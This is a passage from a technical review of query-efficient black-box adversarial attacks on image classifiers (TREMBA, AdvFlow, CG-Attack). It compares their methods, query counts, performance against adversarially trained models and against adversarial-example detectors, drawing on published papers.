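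The margin $\kappa$ sets how far past misclassification the generator is trained to push the surrogate. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss reaches its floor as soon as the surrogate is wrong, so the generator can produce perturbations that only just cross the surrogate's decision boundary. Many of these would fail on another model, whose boundary lies elsewhere. A larger $\kappa$ keeps the loss falling until the wrong class leads by $\kappa$ logits. Huang and Zhang used 200 and report that any large value works well. A lead of 200 logits makes one class $e^{200}$ times as probable as the other, so the floor probably had little effect in practice.

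For ImageNet, the encoder reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 14 × 14 grid with eight numbers at each position. The grid holds 1,568 numbers in total, one ninety-sixth of the image's 150,528 colour values.

### The search on the target model

Against the target model, the attacker encodes the clean image to get $z_0 = E(x)$, decodes this into a perturbation and submits the altered image. If the target errs, the attack ends after one query. Otherwise the attacker updates the code as NAttack updates its mean, but with the trained decoder in place of the hand-made mapping and without standardising the losses:

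$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\eta}{b\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \mathcal{L}_i\, u_i ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the target model's margin loss at the code $z + \sigma u_i$. The weights of the decoder stay fixed throughout. Huang and Zhang used $b = 20$, so each step costs 20 queries, and added momentum and a decaying learning rate. They left out the sign function of the original NES attack, because earlier tests had found the raw estimate more effective, and removed it from the NES attack they compared against as well.

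The smaller space alone improves the gradient estimate. By the formula in the first section, 20 random directions in 1,568 dimensions give an expected cosine of about 0.11 to the gradient with respect to the code, compared with 0.012 in pixel space. But that gradient covers only the changes the decoder can make, so those changes must also affect the target model's output. Huang and Zhang argue that they do, because a generator trained on surrogates produces mostly patterns that are likely to be adversarial. Successful codes should therefore be much less rare than adversarial examples in pixel space, which fill small regions that take a long time to find.

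### Results on ImageNet

Huang and Zhang randomly split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49,000 for training the generator and 1,000 for testing the attacks. They used VGG16, ResNet18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet together as the surrogate. The four target models date from 2014 to 2018. The perturbation budget was 0.03125, and each attack could use up to 50,000 queries per image. All targeted attacks in the table aimed at the class "tench", a freshwater fish.

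Two of the rival attacks in the table also used the surrogates. Trans-NES starts the NES search from a perturbation that a white-box attack has found on them. Trans-P-RGF starts the same way and also biases its random directions towards the surrogates' gradient. The averages charge an attack at the full query limit where it succeeded less often than the best one:

| Task | Target model | NES | AutoZOOM | Trans-NES | Trans-P-RGF | TREMBA |
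|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | VGG19 | 12,283 | 40,195 | 6,854 | 2,262 | 853 |
| Targeted | ResNet34 | 14,418 | 39,681 | 8,737 | 6,309 | 1,206 |
| Targeted | DenseNet121 | 12,538 | 37,628 | 8,627 | 7,263 | 1,124 |
| Targeted | MobileNetV2 | 10,276 | 39,689 | 9,375 | 10,048 | 1,210 |
| Untargeted | VGG19 | 924 | 5,184 | 441 | 130 | 88 |
| Untargeted | ResNet34 | 1,255 | 3,754 | 827 | 371 | 183 |
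| Untargeted | DenseNet121 | 1,235 | 4,567 | 838 | 806 | 172 |
| Untargeted | MobileNetV2 | 872 | 4,213 | 733 | 522 | 61 |

TREMBA needed the fewest queries in every row. It succeeded on all images in the untargeted attacks and on 96.4% to 99.2% in the targeted ones, slightly more than NES on each model. On these models, the generator's limited range rarely, if ever, stopped the attack.

AutoZOOM did worse than plain NES everywhere and reached the target class on only 26% to 32% of images. Unlike Tu and colleagues' own tests, these strictly limited the change to each pixel and used 20 directions per step instead of one. But the number of directions is unlikely to explain the result. When Huang and Zhang varied it for untargeted attacks on DenseNet121, AutoZOOM's average rose to 6,052 queries with ten directions and never dropped below 4,066.

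In the same test, TREMBA needed fewer queries when it used fewer directions per step, averaging 150 with 10 directions, 172 with 20 and 299 with 50.

TREMBA's advantage was smaller on MNIST, where the surrogate was one small convolutional network. TREMBA used 1,064 queries on a retrained copy of that network, half as many as Trans-NES. On a network without convolutions, it used 470 queries and Trans-NES used 818, so the learned patterns transferred to a quite different design, at least for handwritten digits.

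### How much the first query achieves

TREMBA's generator produces the first perturbation before the target model has returned any output, so the first attempt is a transfer attack. Each image on which it succeeds counts as one query in the average. If most successes come this way, a low average is little evidence of how well the search works.

Huang and Zhang do not report how often the first query succeeds, but a minimum can sometimes be calculated from their average query counts (the calculation here is original). An attack that fails on the first query needs at least 21 queries, because a search step takes 20 more. If a share $s$ of the attacks fail on the first query, the average is therefore at least $1 + 20s$. With the larger perturbation budget of 0.05, TREMBA's untargeted attacks averaged 8 queries on both VGG19 and MobileNetV2, so $s$ is at most 35%, and at least 65% of the attacks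 succeeded on the first query. The averages at the standard budget, 61 to 183, are too high to give a minimum.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, reran TREMBA with the original generators, a perturbation budget of 16/255 (about 0.063) and a limit of 500 queries. Untargeted attacks averaged 2.4 queries on VGG19, 5.9 on DenseNet121 and 7.5 on ResNeXt-50, with success rates of at least 98.9%. If they kept the original 20 directions per step, these averages imply that at least 93%, 75% and 67% of the successes, respectively, took one query. Against these classifiers and with perturbation budgets this large, an untargeted TREMBA attack is mostly a transfer attack, with search needed only for the remaining images.

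Targeted attacks, by contrast, clearly rely heavily on the search, since they average around a thousand queries at the standard budget. In Cai and colleagues' test, they still took 70 to 100 queries on average, and 85% to 91% succeeded.

The comparison with Trans-NES helps to separate the effect of the search space from that of the starting point. Both attacks start from a perturbation made on the same surrogates, but Trans-NES then searches over pixels, while TREMBA searches over the generator's code. On VGG19, NES averaged 12,283 queries, Trans-NES 6,854 and TREMBA 853, so the search space seems to matter more than the starting point. However, TREMBA's first perturbation comes from a generator and may transfer better than the one Trans-NES uses. Huang and Zhang do not report a pixel search started from TREMBA's first perturbation, which would settle this.

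### Ten images on Google Cloud Vision

Huang and Zhang also attacked Google's commercial image-labelling service, whose training data and label set they did not know. They used ten images, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 500 queries per image. An attack succeeded if it changed the top label. TREMBA changed the top label for a photograph of a shark to "green".

TREMBA succeeded on nine images with an average of 8 queries. NES succeeded on seven with an average of 245, Trans-NES on seven with 114, and Trans-P-RGF on six with 167.

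Ten images are too few to show much. For nine successes in ten attempts, the usual exact 95% confidence interval is about 55% to nearly 100%, so TREMBA's true success rate could well be no higher than the 70% that two other attacks reached. Most of the gap in average queries seems to come from the queries counted for failed images. If Huang and Zhang averaged here as they did elsewhere, then without those queries Trans-NES needed about four queries per success and Trans-P-RGF about one. Both attacks start from a perturbation made on the surrogates. TREMBA's remaining advantage over them is that it succeeded on two or three more images.

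TREMBA did less well in a later test on a different service. In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked the tagging service Imagga on 20 images and required all three original top labels to disappear. TREMBA succeeded on 13 images, with an average of 87 queries.

### Whether a small space is enough

TREMBA's code is about a hundredth the size of the image, so TREMBA might need fewer queries only because it searches a low-dimensional space. To check, Huang and Zhang reduced the search dimension of two other attacks and repeated the untargeted ImageNet test.

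Huang and Zhang shrank AutoZOOM's code to 512 numbers, and its success rate fell from 94–96% to 64–72%. On VGG19, its average query count rose from 5,184 to 19,684. They also matched the subspace in Trans-P-RGF to the dimension of TREMBA's code. Trans-P-RGF then needed more queries on three models, for instance 194 instead of 130 on VGG19. It needed fewer on DenseNet121, 610 instead of 806, although Huang and Zhang summarise the change as no improvement.

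These results show that not every small search space works well, which agrees with the earlier comparison of frequency bands. Huang and Zhang never varied the size of TREMBA's code, so a generator with a code of 500 or 5,000 numbers might do better or worse.

Huang and Zhang support the positive half of their explanation mainly with pictures. The perturbations aimed at "tench" contain something like fish scales, those aimed at birds contain feathers, and those aimed at snakes contain snake bodies, while a white-box attack on the surrogates produces what looks like noise. If many classifiers recognise a fish by its scales, a pattern of scales should fool many of them. This is plausible, and it fits the good results on targeted attacks, where ordinary transfer is weakest. But Huang and Zhang did not test whether the attack needs more queries when the visible patterns are removed.

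### Dependence on the surrogates

Two of the four target models, VGG19 and ResNet34, are deeper versions of the surrogates VGG16 and ResNet18. The low query counts could therefore overstate how well the attack would work against an unfamiliar architecture.

In the main results, TREMBA does not seem to depend on having a surrogate from the target's architecture family. DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 had no relative among the surrogates, yet TREMBA needed about as many queries for targeted attacks on them as on ResNet34. In the untargeted attacks, MobileNetV2 was the easiest of the four targets and ResNet34 the hardest. Family resemblance mattered much more to Trans-P-RGF, whose targeted average rose from 2,262 queries on VGG19 to 10,048 on MobileNetV2. TREMBA's lead over it grew from a factor of 2.7 to 8.3. A surrogate's gradient at one image seems to carry over to unrelated architectures much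 less well than the patterns a generator has learned.

Huang and Zhang trained generators on two, three and four surrogate models, and the attack improved with each added surrogate. It outperformed Trans-NES and Trans-P-RGF in every case.

Feng and colleagues obtained much higher query counts when they attacked each of Huang and Zhang's four surrogate classifiers in turn, using the other three as surrogates. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, untargeted TREMBA attacks averaged between 196 and 332 queries, whereas Huang and Zhang had reported 8 to 27 at the same budget. Even on the easiest model the median was 81 queries, so the first query fooled fewer than half of the images. The very low figures therefore depend on the set-up, which differed in that Feng and colleagues had one surrogate fewer, different target models, and test images from only ten classes. A lack of surrogates related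 to the target cannot be the whole reason for the higher counts, because DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 had none either in Huang and Zhang's tests and took 19 and 8 queries.

All these surrogates had learned from the same training images as their targets, which a real attacker may be unable to arrange. Feng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by splitting the training set in two, once by images and once by classes, and training the surrogates on one half and the targets on the other:

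| Target model | Same training data | Different images | Different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 121 | 247 | 189 |
| DenseNet | 126 | 149 | 175 |
| VGG | 126 | 196 | 226 |
| PyramidNet | 82 | 144 | 168 |

TREMBA's average query count rose in every case, by between 18% and 105%, and its success rate fell by up to six percentage points on three of the four models. With different images, NES needed fewer queries than before on three of the four retrained targets, so the targets were not simply harder to attack. The generator therefore loses some of its value when the training data differ, but it remains useful even when surrogates and targets have no class in common.

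A larger change in the type of network could weaken the attack more. All of TREMBA's ImageNet surrogates and targets were convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small local patches. Vision transformers, which came into wide use after 2020, work differently. In 2022, Cai and colleagues tested perturbations made on 20 surrogates against six other models, five convolutional networks and one transformer. The perturbations fooled the convolutional networks on nearly 100% of images, but the transformer on only 63%, and on only 18% with the first query. Their attack was not TREMBA, but one of its surrogates was itself a transformer, so a generator trained only on convolutional networks would be unlikely to do better.

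### Defended models

Huang and Zhang ran untargeted attacks on two adversarially trained classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 0.03125. On CIFAR-10, TREMBA succeeded on 42.7% of images with an average of 2,528 queries. AutoZOOM came second, with 33.7% and 14,870 queries. On ImageNet, against a ResNeXt-101 that also has layers that remove noise from its internal features, TREMBA succeeded on 49.6% with 5,985 queries, and AutoZOOM on 38.8% with 14,605. Huang and Zhang suspect that AutoZOOM's smooth, low-frequency patterns work better against defended models than against ordinary models.

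The generators for these attacks were trained on surrogates with the same kind of defence as the target. The attacker must therefore know or guess how the defender trained the model, and have a similarly trained one. A generator trained on ordinary classifiers might have done much worse, but Huang and Zhang report no test of this.

The nine-point lead in success rate on CIFAR-10 also looks less impressive when compared with stronger attacks. In the independent benchmark described earlier, NAttack succeeded without a surrogate on about 44% of images against a comparable model, though with a limit of 20,000 queries. TREMBA's main contribution here is probably using fewer queries.

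Since a defended surrogate is harder for a generator to fool, Huang and Zhang also tried improving the starting code $z_0$ by gradient descent on the surrogate before the first query. The attack then succeeded on more images within the first few queries, but the final success rates barely changed, at 41.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on ImageNet. The average number of queries rose to 4,994 on CIFAR-10 and fell to 4,771 on ImageNet.

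When Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with defended surrogates, TREMBA succeeded on 56.2% of images against their CIFAR-10 model and 51.3% against their ImageNet model. SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient and uses no surrogate, reached 58.1% and 60.1% with fewer queries. On these two models, a learned generator gave no clear advantage over a good search without one.

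### One generator per target class

The target label $t$ is part of the training loss, so a targeted generator can aim at only one class. An attacker who wants to choose freely among ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs 1,000 generators. Huang and Zhang trained each of their generators for 500 passes over 49,000 images, so all four surrogates had to evaluate 24.5 million training examples per class. They suggested a single generator that takes the class as an additional input, but left it for future work.

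The TREMBA experiments used six target classes: tench, dipper, American chameleon, night snake, ruffed grouse and black swan. All six are animals, and most have distinctive scales or feathers. If TREMBA works by painting such textures onto the image, it could do worse on classes that people and classifiers recognise by their outline, such as many tools or pieces of furniture.

Cai and colleagues ran into the same restriction. Their data set assigned each image its own target label, but they could test TREMBA only on the six classes for which trained generators existed. Their own attack, BASES, has no generator. For every query, it runs a white-box attack on a weighted mixture of surrogates, and it uses the target model's outputs only to adjust the weights. With 20 surrogates, it needed 1.8 to 3.0 queries on average for targeted attacks and succeeded on 96% to nearly 100% of images. Much of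 its lead over TREMBA may come from using 20 surrogates rather than four. When both attacks used the same four, BASES still succeeded more often at low query counts, but TREMBA reached a higher success rate with more queries.

BASES works for any target class without further training, but it does its computation during the attack. Preparing one query on a 2018 graphics card took about 18 seconds with 20 surrogates and 2.4 seconds with four. TREMBA trains its generator before the attack, so each query needs only one pass through the decoder.

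## AdvFlow: searching the latent space of a flow trained on clean images

AdvFlow's attacker needs only clean images for training, whereas TREMBA's needs surrogate classifiers to train the generator. The attacker uses the images to train a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into images, and then searches the flow's latent space for a code whose image fools the target model. Training involves no classifier, so the flow learns nothing about which perturbations are adversarial. Its latent space also has as many dimensions as the image, so any saving in queries must come from the shape of the perturbations. In its inventors' 2020 tests, AdvFlow needed four times as many queries as NAttack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, but fewer than half as many on adversarially trained ones.

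### How a normalizing flow models images

A flow is a function $f$ that turns a code $z$ into an image $x = f(z)$. The code has one entry for every colour value of the image and follows a standard normal distribution. Because $f$ is invertible, every image has exactly one code, $z = f^{-1}(x)$, and the flow assigns every image an exact probability density.

The density follows from how much $f$ stretches space. If a function of one variable doubles all lengths, the same probability covers twice the length, so the density halves. In many dimensions, the stretching factor is the determinant of the Jacobian $J = \partial f / \partial z$, a matrix that lists how fast each colour value changes with each entry of the code. This gives the change-of-variables formula:

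$$p(x) = p(z)\, \left| \det J \right|^{-1}.$$

The attacker trains the flow by adjusting its weights to maximize the average $\log p(x)$ over the training images. This requires no labels.

A flow for two neighbouring pixels shows what such a model can learn. Measure each pixel's brightness from its average, in standard deviations, and suppose that the two have a correlation of 0.8. A flow that fits them exactly is

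$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.8\, z_1 + 0.6\, z_2, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The equal pair $(1, 1)$ has the code $(1, 0.33)$, close to the centre of the normal distribution, while the opposite pair $(1, -1)$ has the code $(1, -3)$, far from it. The determinant is 0.6 in both cases, so the flow gives the equal pair about 85 times the probability density of the opposite pair.

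For real images, the function must be far more flexible, yet still easy to invert. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows*, used a design called Real NVP. Each layer splits its input into two halves and changes each half using the other:

$$x_1 = z_1 \odot e^{s_1(z_2)} + t_1(z_2), \qquad x_2 = z_2 \odot e^{s_2(x_1)} + t_2(x_1),$$

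where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $s_1, s_2, t_1, t_2$ are ordinary neural networks. To invert the layer, one computes $s_2$ and $t_2$ from the known $x_1$, solves the second equation for $z_2$, and then solves the first for $z_1$. The networks themselves never have to be inverted. The determinant is also cheap, since its logarithm is just the sum of all entries of $s_1$ and $s_2$. For an arbitrary function, the cost of the determinant would grow with the cube of the number of colour values.

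### The search

The attack relies on the observation that nearby codes in a trained flow usually give visually similar images. The attacker can therefore start from the code of the clean image and look around it. The same three researchers set out the full method in *AdvFlow*:

1. Encode the clean image, $z_{\text{clean}} = f^{-1}(x)$, and set the mean $\mu$ to a small random vector.
2. Draw $b$ vectors $u_i$ from a standard normal distribution and form the codes $z_i = z_{\text{clean}} + \mu + \sigma u_i$.
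3. Decode each code into the image $f(z_i)$ and clip it to the perturbation budget.
4. Query the target model with all $b$ images, use the standardised margin losses $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_i$ to move the mean, $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \dfrac{\alpha}{b} \sum_i \hat{\mathcal{L}}_i\, u_i$, and return to step 2.

The flow's weights stay fixed during the search. Apart from the starting point, the search is the same as NAttack's, with the flow in place of the tanh formula. The settings were $\sigma = 0.1$, $b = 20$, a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.02 and at most 500 steps, or 10,000 queries. In the comparison, both attacks used the same noise level, sample size and learning rate, with settings tuned on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

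The earlier version by Dolatabadi and colleagues instead updates the mean by averaging the latent changes of the samples with the lowest losses, and it stops as soon as any sample fools the target. Using the best four of 20 samples, it averaged 992 queries on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 950 for the NES update. On one of the defended classifiers, it averaged 842 queries, compared with 924 for the NES update. The choice of update therefore matters much less than the choice between flow and tanh.

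A CIFAR-10 code has 3,072 entries, as many as the image has colour values. 20 random directions therefore give the same expected cosine to the gradient in latent space as in pixel space, which is 0.08 by the formula in the first section. Every possible image has a code, even white noise, so invertibility alone doesn't guarantee that the perturbations lie on the image manifold (the region that natural images occupy), as Dolatabadi and colleagues say they do. Training changes how easily a small step in latent space reaches each kind of image.

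### How latent noise becomes a pattern

Let $\delta_z$ be a small change to the code and $\delta$ the resulting change to the image. The central lemma of *AdvFlow* is

$$\delta = f\big(f^{-1}(x) + \delta_z\big) - x \;\approx\; J\, \delta_z .$$

The proof uses a first-order Taylor expansion of $f$ around the code $z = f^{-1}(x)$. Since $f(z) = x$, the perturbation is $\delta = f(z + \delta_z) - x \approx J \delta_z$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $z$. If the entries of $\delta_z$ are independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then $\delta$ is approximately normal with covariance $\sigma^2 J J^\top$. Unless $JJ^\top$ is diagonal, the pixels no longer change independently.

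In the two-pixel flow, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes the first pixel by $0.1\,u_1$ and the second by $0.08\,u_1 + 0.06\,u_2$. Both changes have a standard deviation of 0.1. Because they share $u_1$, their correlation is 0.8, the same as between the pixels themselves. The two pixels move in the same direction in about 80% of draws, compared with 50% for independent noise.

On CIFAR-10, NAttack applies its tanh formula to each pixel separately, so the Jacobian is diagonal and the noise stays independent across pixels. AdvFlow concludes that NAttack cannot generate AdvFlow's perturbations, which is too strong, because the lemma describes only the random noise around the mean, and the queries can push NAttack's mean into any pattern. Independent noise only makes smooth patterns rare among the samples. On ImageNet, NAttack enlarges a coarse grid, so the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated.

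The lemma also makes it possible to work out when a flow should save queries (the calculation here is original). If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top g$. A step against it changes the image by a multiple of $-JJ^\top g$, whereas a search over pixels would use $-g$. The flow therefore enlarges the parts of the gradient that resemble its own typical patterns and shrinks the rest. For a gradient of length 1 and a small number of samples $b$, the squared cosine between the estimated step and the pixel gradient is roughly

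$$\cos^2 \approx b\, \frac{g^\top J J^\top g}{\operatorname{tr}(J J^\top)} .$$

The fraction is the share of the noise's total variance that lies along the gradient. For independent noise with equal variance in each of $d$ dimensions, it is $1/d$. In the two-pixel example, 90% of the variance lies along a gradient that brightens both pixels, compared with 50% for independent noise, but only 10% lies along a gradient that brightens one pixel and darkens the other. A trained flow can therefore reduce or increase the number of queries, depending on whether the target model is sensitive to patterns like those in photographs.

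### Queries on CIFAR-10

*AdvFlow* compares untargeted attacks on a Wide-ResNet, a 2016 design, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Three of the four classifiers had some form of adversarial training. Free adversarial training reuses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights, Fast adversarial training shortens the training schedule, and the third variant adds the task of predicting how far an image has been rotated. SimBA is a simple attack that adds or subtracts one fixed wave pattern at a time and learns nothing beforehand. The query averages cover only images on which all four attacks succeeded:

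| Classifier | Success: NAttack | Success: AdvFlow | Queries: Bandits | Queries: SimBA | Queries: NAttack | Queries: AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 99.4% | 553 | 238 | 238 | 949 |
| Free | 39.0% | 41.2% | 1,063 | 463 | 875 | 422 |
| Fast | 36.9% | 40.2% | 1,066 | 429 | 973 | 437 |
| With rotations | 38.0% | 40.7% | 1,085 | 472 | 942 | 425 |

The flow made the search much slower on the undefended classifier. Both attacks checked for success only every 200 queries, so no query count can be lower than 200. NAttack's average of 238 therefore implies that it had succeeded on at least 81% of these images by the first check.

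On the defended classifiers, AdvFlow needed fewer than half as many queries as NAttack and succeeded on two to three percentage points more images. There was little room for a larger gain in success rate, since even a white-box attack with 100 gradient steps had a success rate of only 47.5% on the Free model.

AdvFlow's speed hardly depends on the defence, while NAttack slows down considerably against defended classifiers. Averaged over all its successes, AdvFlow took 924 queries on the Free model and 950 on the undefended one. The lower figure of 422 for the Free model covers only images on which all four attacks succeed, so it doesn't show that defended classifiers are easier to attack. Those images are mostly easy ones, and on a defended classifier they leave out many of the harder successes.

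*AdvFlow* attributes this to defended classifiers relying on different, higher-level features, which perturbations shaped like the image can disturb. This explanation agrees with the calculation above and with Huang and Zhang's suspicion that AutoZOOM's smooth patterns suit defended models. It also fits the transfer results, in which AdvFlow's examples transferred more readily between defended classifiers than from defended to undefended ones.

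SimBA's results suggest that much of the benefit may come from smoothness, which an attacker does not have to learn. SimBA used low-frequency waves, and its query count was within about 12% of AdvFlow's on every defended CIFAR-10 model. On the Street View House Numbers set (SVHN), it needed fewer queries than AdvFlow on all three defended models (365 against 693 on the Free model, for example). SimBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 was about five percentage points lower than AdvFlow's, though its original design limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation and may not use the whole query allowance on small images.

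Feng and colleagues later ran both AdvFlow and NAttack, with mixed results on undefended models. In untargeted attacks on four CIFAR-10 classifiers, AdvFlow averaged 841 to 1,079 queries and NAttack 676 to 902, a much smaller gap than the fourfold one above. AdvFlow needed fewer queries on three of four ImageNet classifiers. It also needed fewer in targeted attacks, which the original experiments did not include. With "airplane" as the target class, AdvFlow took 908 to 1,144 queries on the CIFAR-10 models, while NAttack took 1,569 to 3,233.

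In their test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AdvFlow again did better than NAttack, with a success rate of 36.8% at 2,386 queries against 26.1% at 4,754. SignHunter, which has no learned prior, did better than both and averaged only 986 queries. It had also done better than TREMBA. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) still describes AdvFlow as highly realistic in its setting but query-intensive.

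### Larger images and an untrained flow

Training a flow on full-size ImageNet photographs takes a great deal of computation, because every layer must keep all the dimensions. In the appendix of *AdvFlow*, the attacker avoids this by training the flow on 64 by 64 pixel images and running the search on a reduced copy $x_{\text{low}}$ of the clean image. For each sample, the attacker computes the change $f(z_i) - x_{\text{low}}$, enlarges it by bilinear interpolation and adds it to the original photograph. The photograph keeps its fine detail because only the perturbation is computed at low resolution.

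This version searches over 12,288 numbers instead of 150,528, so it combines the flow with the kind of coarse grid that ZOO and NAttack use. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and the same budget and query limit as before:

| Target model | Success: NAttack | Success: AdvFlow | Queries: NAttack | Queries: AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 95.1% | 87.5% | 681 | 1,516 |
| VGG16 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 396 | 1,239 |
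| ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 95.6% | 604 | 1,501 |
| ResNet-50, Fast adversarial training | 34.0% | 57.2% | 2,171 | 382 |

The pattern from CIFAR-10 is stronger here. On the defended ResNet-50, AdvFlow succeeded on 23 percentage points more images than NAttack and used less than a fifth of the queries. Bandits was the next best attack on this model, with a success rate of 50.8% and 915 queries.

Training the flow on photographs made the attack slower on the three undefended models. The same appendix reports results for a flow whose weights are still random, which needed an average of 375 queries on Inception v3, 300 on VGG16 and 371 on ResNet-50. These averages are about a quarter of the trained flow's and well below NAttack's 418 to 745 on the same images. (The averages for the trained and random flows cover slightly different images, because each comparison includes only the images on which every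 attack succeeds.) The paper describes this as giving up a little performance to make the perturbations look like the data, but a fourfold increase in queries is large.

The comparison on the defended ResNet-50 did not include the random flow, so it doesn't show whether AdvFlow's advantage there comes from what the flow has learned or from using a flow at all. The reason the random flow beat NAttack is also unclear. The random flow's noise may have been larger, since NAttack's tanh formula at least halves every step.

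In *AFLOW*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested AdvFlow with smaller perturbation budgets on another set of ImageNet images. Its success rate on an undefended ResNet-152 fell from 77.4% at 4/255 to 17.8% at 1/255. PGD, a standard white-box attack, reached 95.3% and 26.4% at the same budgets. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, AdvFlow outperformed PGD at 4/255, 46.6% to 41.0%. PGD was probably not at full strength, since an attack with exact gradients should be able to do at least as well as one without them. Liu and colleagues ran it with a toolkit's default settings.

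### Flows trained on other images

The flow in the main CIFAR-10 experiment learned from the same 50,000 training images as the target model, which a real attacker may not have. *AdvFlow* includes two tests of whether this matters. In one, the flow learned from 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier had never seen, and the attack ran on the remaining 1,000. In the other, it learned from CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size but different classes. The table gives success rates and average queries over all successes:

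| Classifier | Original training images | 9,000 unseen images | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4%, 950 | 98.9%, 950 | 98.7%, 1,198 |
| Free | 41.2%, 924 | 40.2%, 962 | 40.0%, 955 |
| Fast | 40.2%, 964 | 40.9%, 1,115 | 38.8%, 1,018 |
| With rotations | 40.7%, 881 | 40.3%, 877 | 39.3%, 911 |

With CIFAR-100, the average rose by 3% to 6% on the defended classifiers and by 26% on the undefended one. TREMBA usually lost more when its surrogates were trained on different data from the target. The experiments differ in other ways, but one would expect AdvFlow to lose less, because a surrogate may learn features that its target does not share, while the statistics of small photographs are similar across collections. Neither test used a very different kind of image, such as medical scans.

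### Whether detectors can find the examples

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and place a detector in front of it. Many detectors assume that adversarial examples follow a different distribution from clean images. AdvFlow is meant to violate that assumption, and its clearest success in the paper is evading detectors.

The tests used three detectors, which all use the internal features of a ResNet-34 classifier. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest one. Res-Flow replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution modelled by a flow. LID estimates how many dimensions the data seem to fill around an image, which tends to be higher for adversarial examples. Each detector was trained on 10% of a collection of clean, noisy and adversarial images and tested on the rest.

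The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), in per cent. An AUROC is the probability that the detector finds a random adversarial example more suspicious than a random legitimate image, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Data | Detector | NAttack | AdvFlow, untrained flow | AdvFlow, trained flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 78.7 | 84.4 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 98.0 | 99.5 | 66.9 |
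| CIFAR-10 | Res-Flow | 97.9 | 99.4 | 67.0 |
| SVHN | LID | 57.7 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 73.2 | 74.7 | 64.7 |
| SVHN | Res-Flow | 69.7 | 74.9 | 64.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the trained flow reduced the Mahalanobis detector's performance from near-perfect to only moderately better than guessing. The untrained flow serves as a control. Its perturbations also have dependent pixels, as the lemma requires, but the detectors caught them slightly more easily than NAttack's. Dependence between pixels therefore hides a perturbation only if it is the kind found in photographs.

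The effect is much weaker on SVHN, where NAttack was already hard to detect. LID detected AdvFlow's examples there slightly more easily than NAttack's (61.1 against 57.7). All six scores for the trained flow are above 50, so its examples do not follow exactly the same distribution as clean images.

*AdvFlow* also reports that its adversarial examples are closer to the clean images in the flow's latent space than NAttack's are. This is weaker evidence, because AdvFlow searches near the clean image in that same space.

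Liu and colleagues reran the three detectors on AdvFlow and obtained similar figures, including 66.9 for Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10 and 62.6 for LID on SVHN. The detectors scored above 90 in every case on two simple white-box attacks, FGSM and BIM. The low scores on AdvFlow are thus reproducible, though only for detectors published by 2020.

Tests of newer detectors on AdvFlow's examples are hard to find. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) comes closest. It introduced two detectors and tested them on CG-Attack, whose flow models perturbations instead of clean images. Both detectors outperformed LID and Mahalanobis, though Mahalanobis also did well. Sampling from a flow evidently does not hide an attack if the flow was trained on something other than clean images.

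More recently, flows have also been used for defence. *FlowPure* (2025) removes perturbations before classification with continuous normalizing flows, which transform an image gradually along a learned velocity field. Its preliminary detector relies on the intuition that adversarial examples lie outside the region of natural images and therefore start with a higher velocity than clean ones. AdvFlow's examples would be a hard test of that intuition, because its search favours changes that fit a flow's model of natural images.

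## CG-Attack: a conditional distribution of perturbations learned from surrogates

Like AdvFlow, CG-Attack uses a normalizing flow, but its flow models perturbations instead of clean images. The attacker trains the flow on surrogates, as in TREMBA, and then uses queries to adjust part of it to the target model. Feng and colleagues introduced the attack in the paper that also compared TREMBA and AdvFlow with SignHunter. On CIFAR-10, CG-Attack's first perturbation fooled the target on most images. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, it did little better than SignHunter, which has no learned prior.

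### A flow conditioned on the image

Many different perturbations within the budget may fool a classifier on a given image $x$. CG-Attack tries to learn their whole distribution, $p(\delta \mid x)$. Its flow turns a code $z$ into a perturbation $\delta$, and the code comes from a normal distribution with an adjustable mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot z_0, \qquad z_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \delta = g_\phi(z;\, x).$$

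The weights $\phi$ define the mapping. Small auxiliary networks take the image as input and compute the scales, shifts and mixing matrices that the flow's layers use, so the same code gives a different perturbation for each image. To check that the conditioning was needed, Feng and colleagues collected random perturbations that fooled a ResNet on individual CIFAR-10 images and found that most of them failed on other images.

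For ImageNet, the flow produces only the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis, or 2,352 numbers. This restriction is the hand-made prior of Guo and colleagues, and the attack depends heavily on it. When the flow produced all frequencies, the success rate fell from 97–100% to 61–73%, and the average number of queries rose from 77–210 to 773–1,139. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, removing half the frequencies along each axis cut the success rate from about 100% to 82–87%.

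### Training on surrogates

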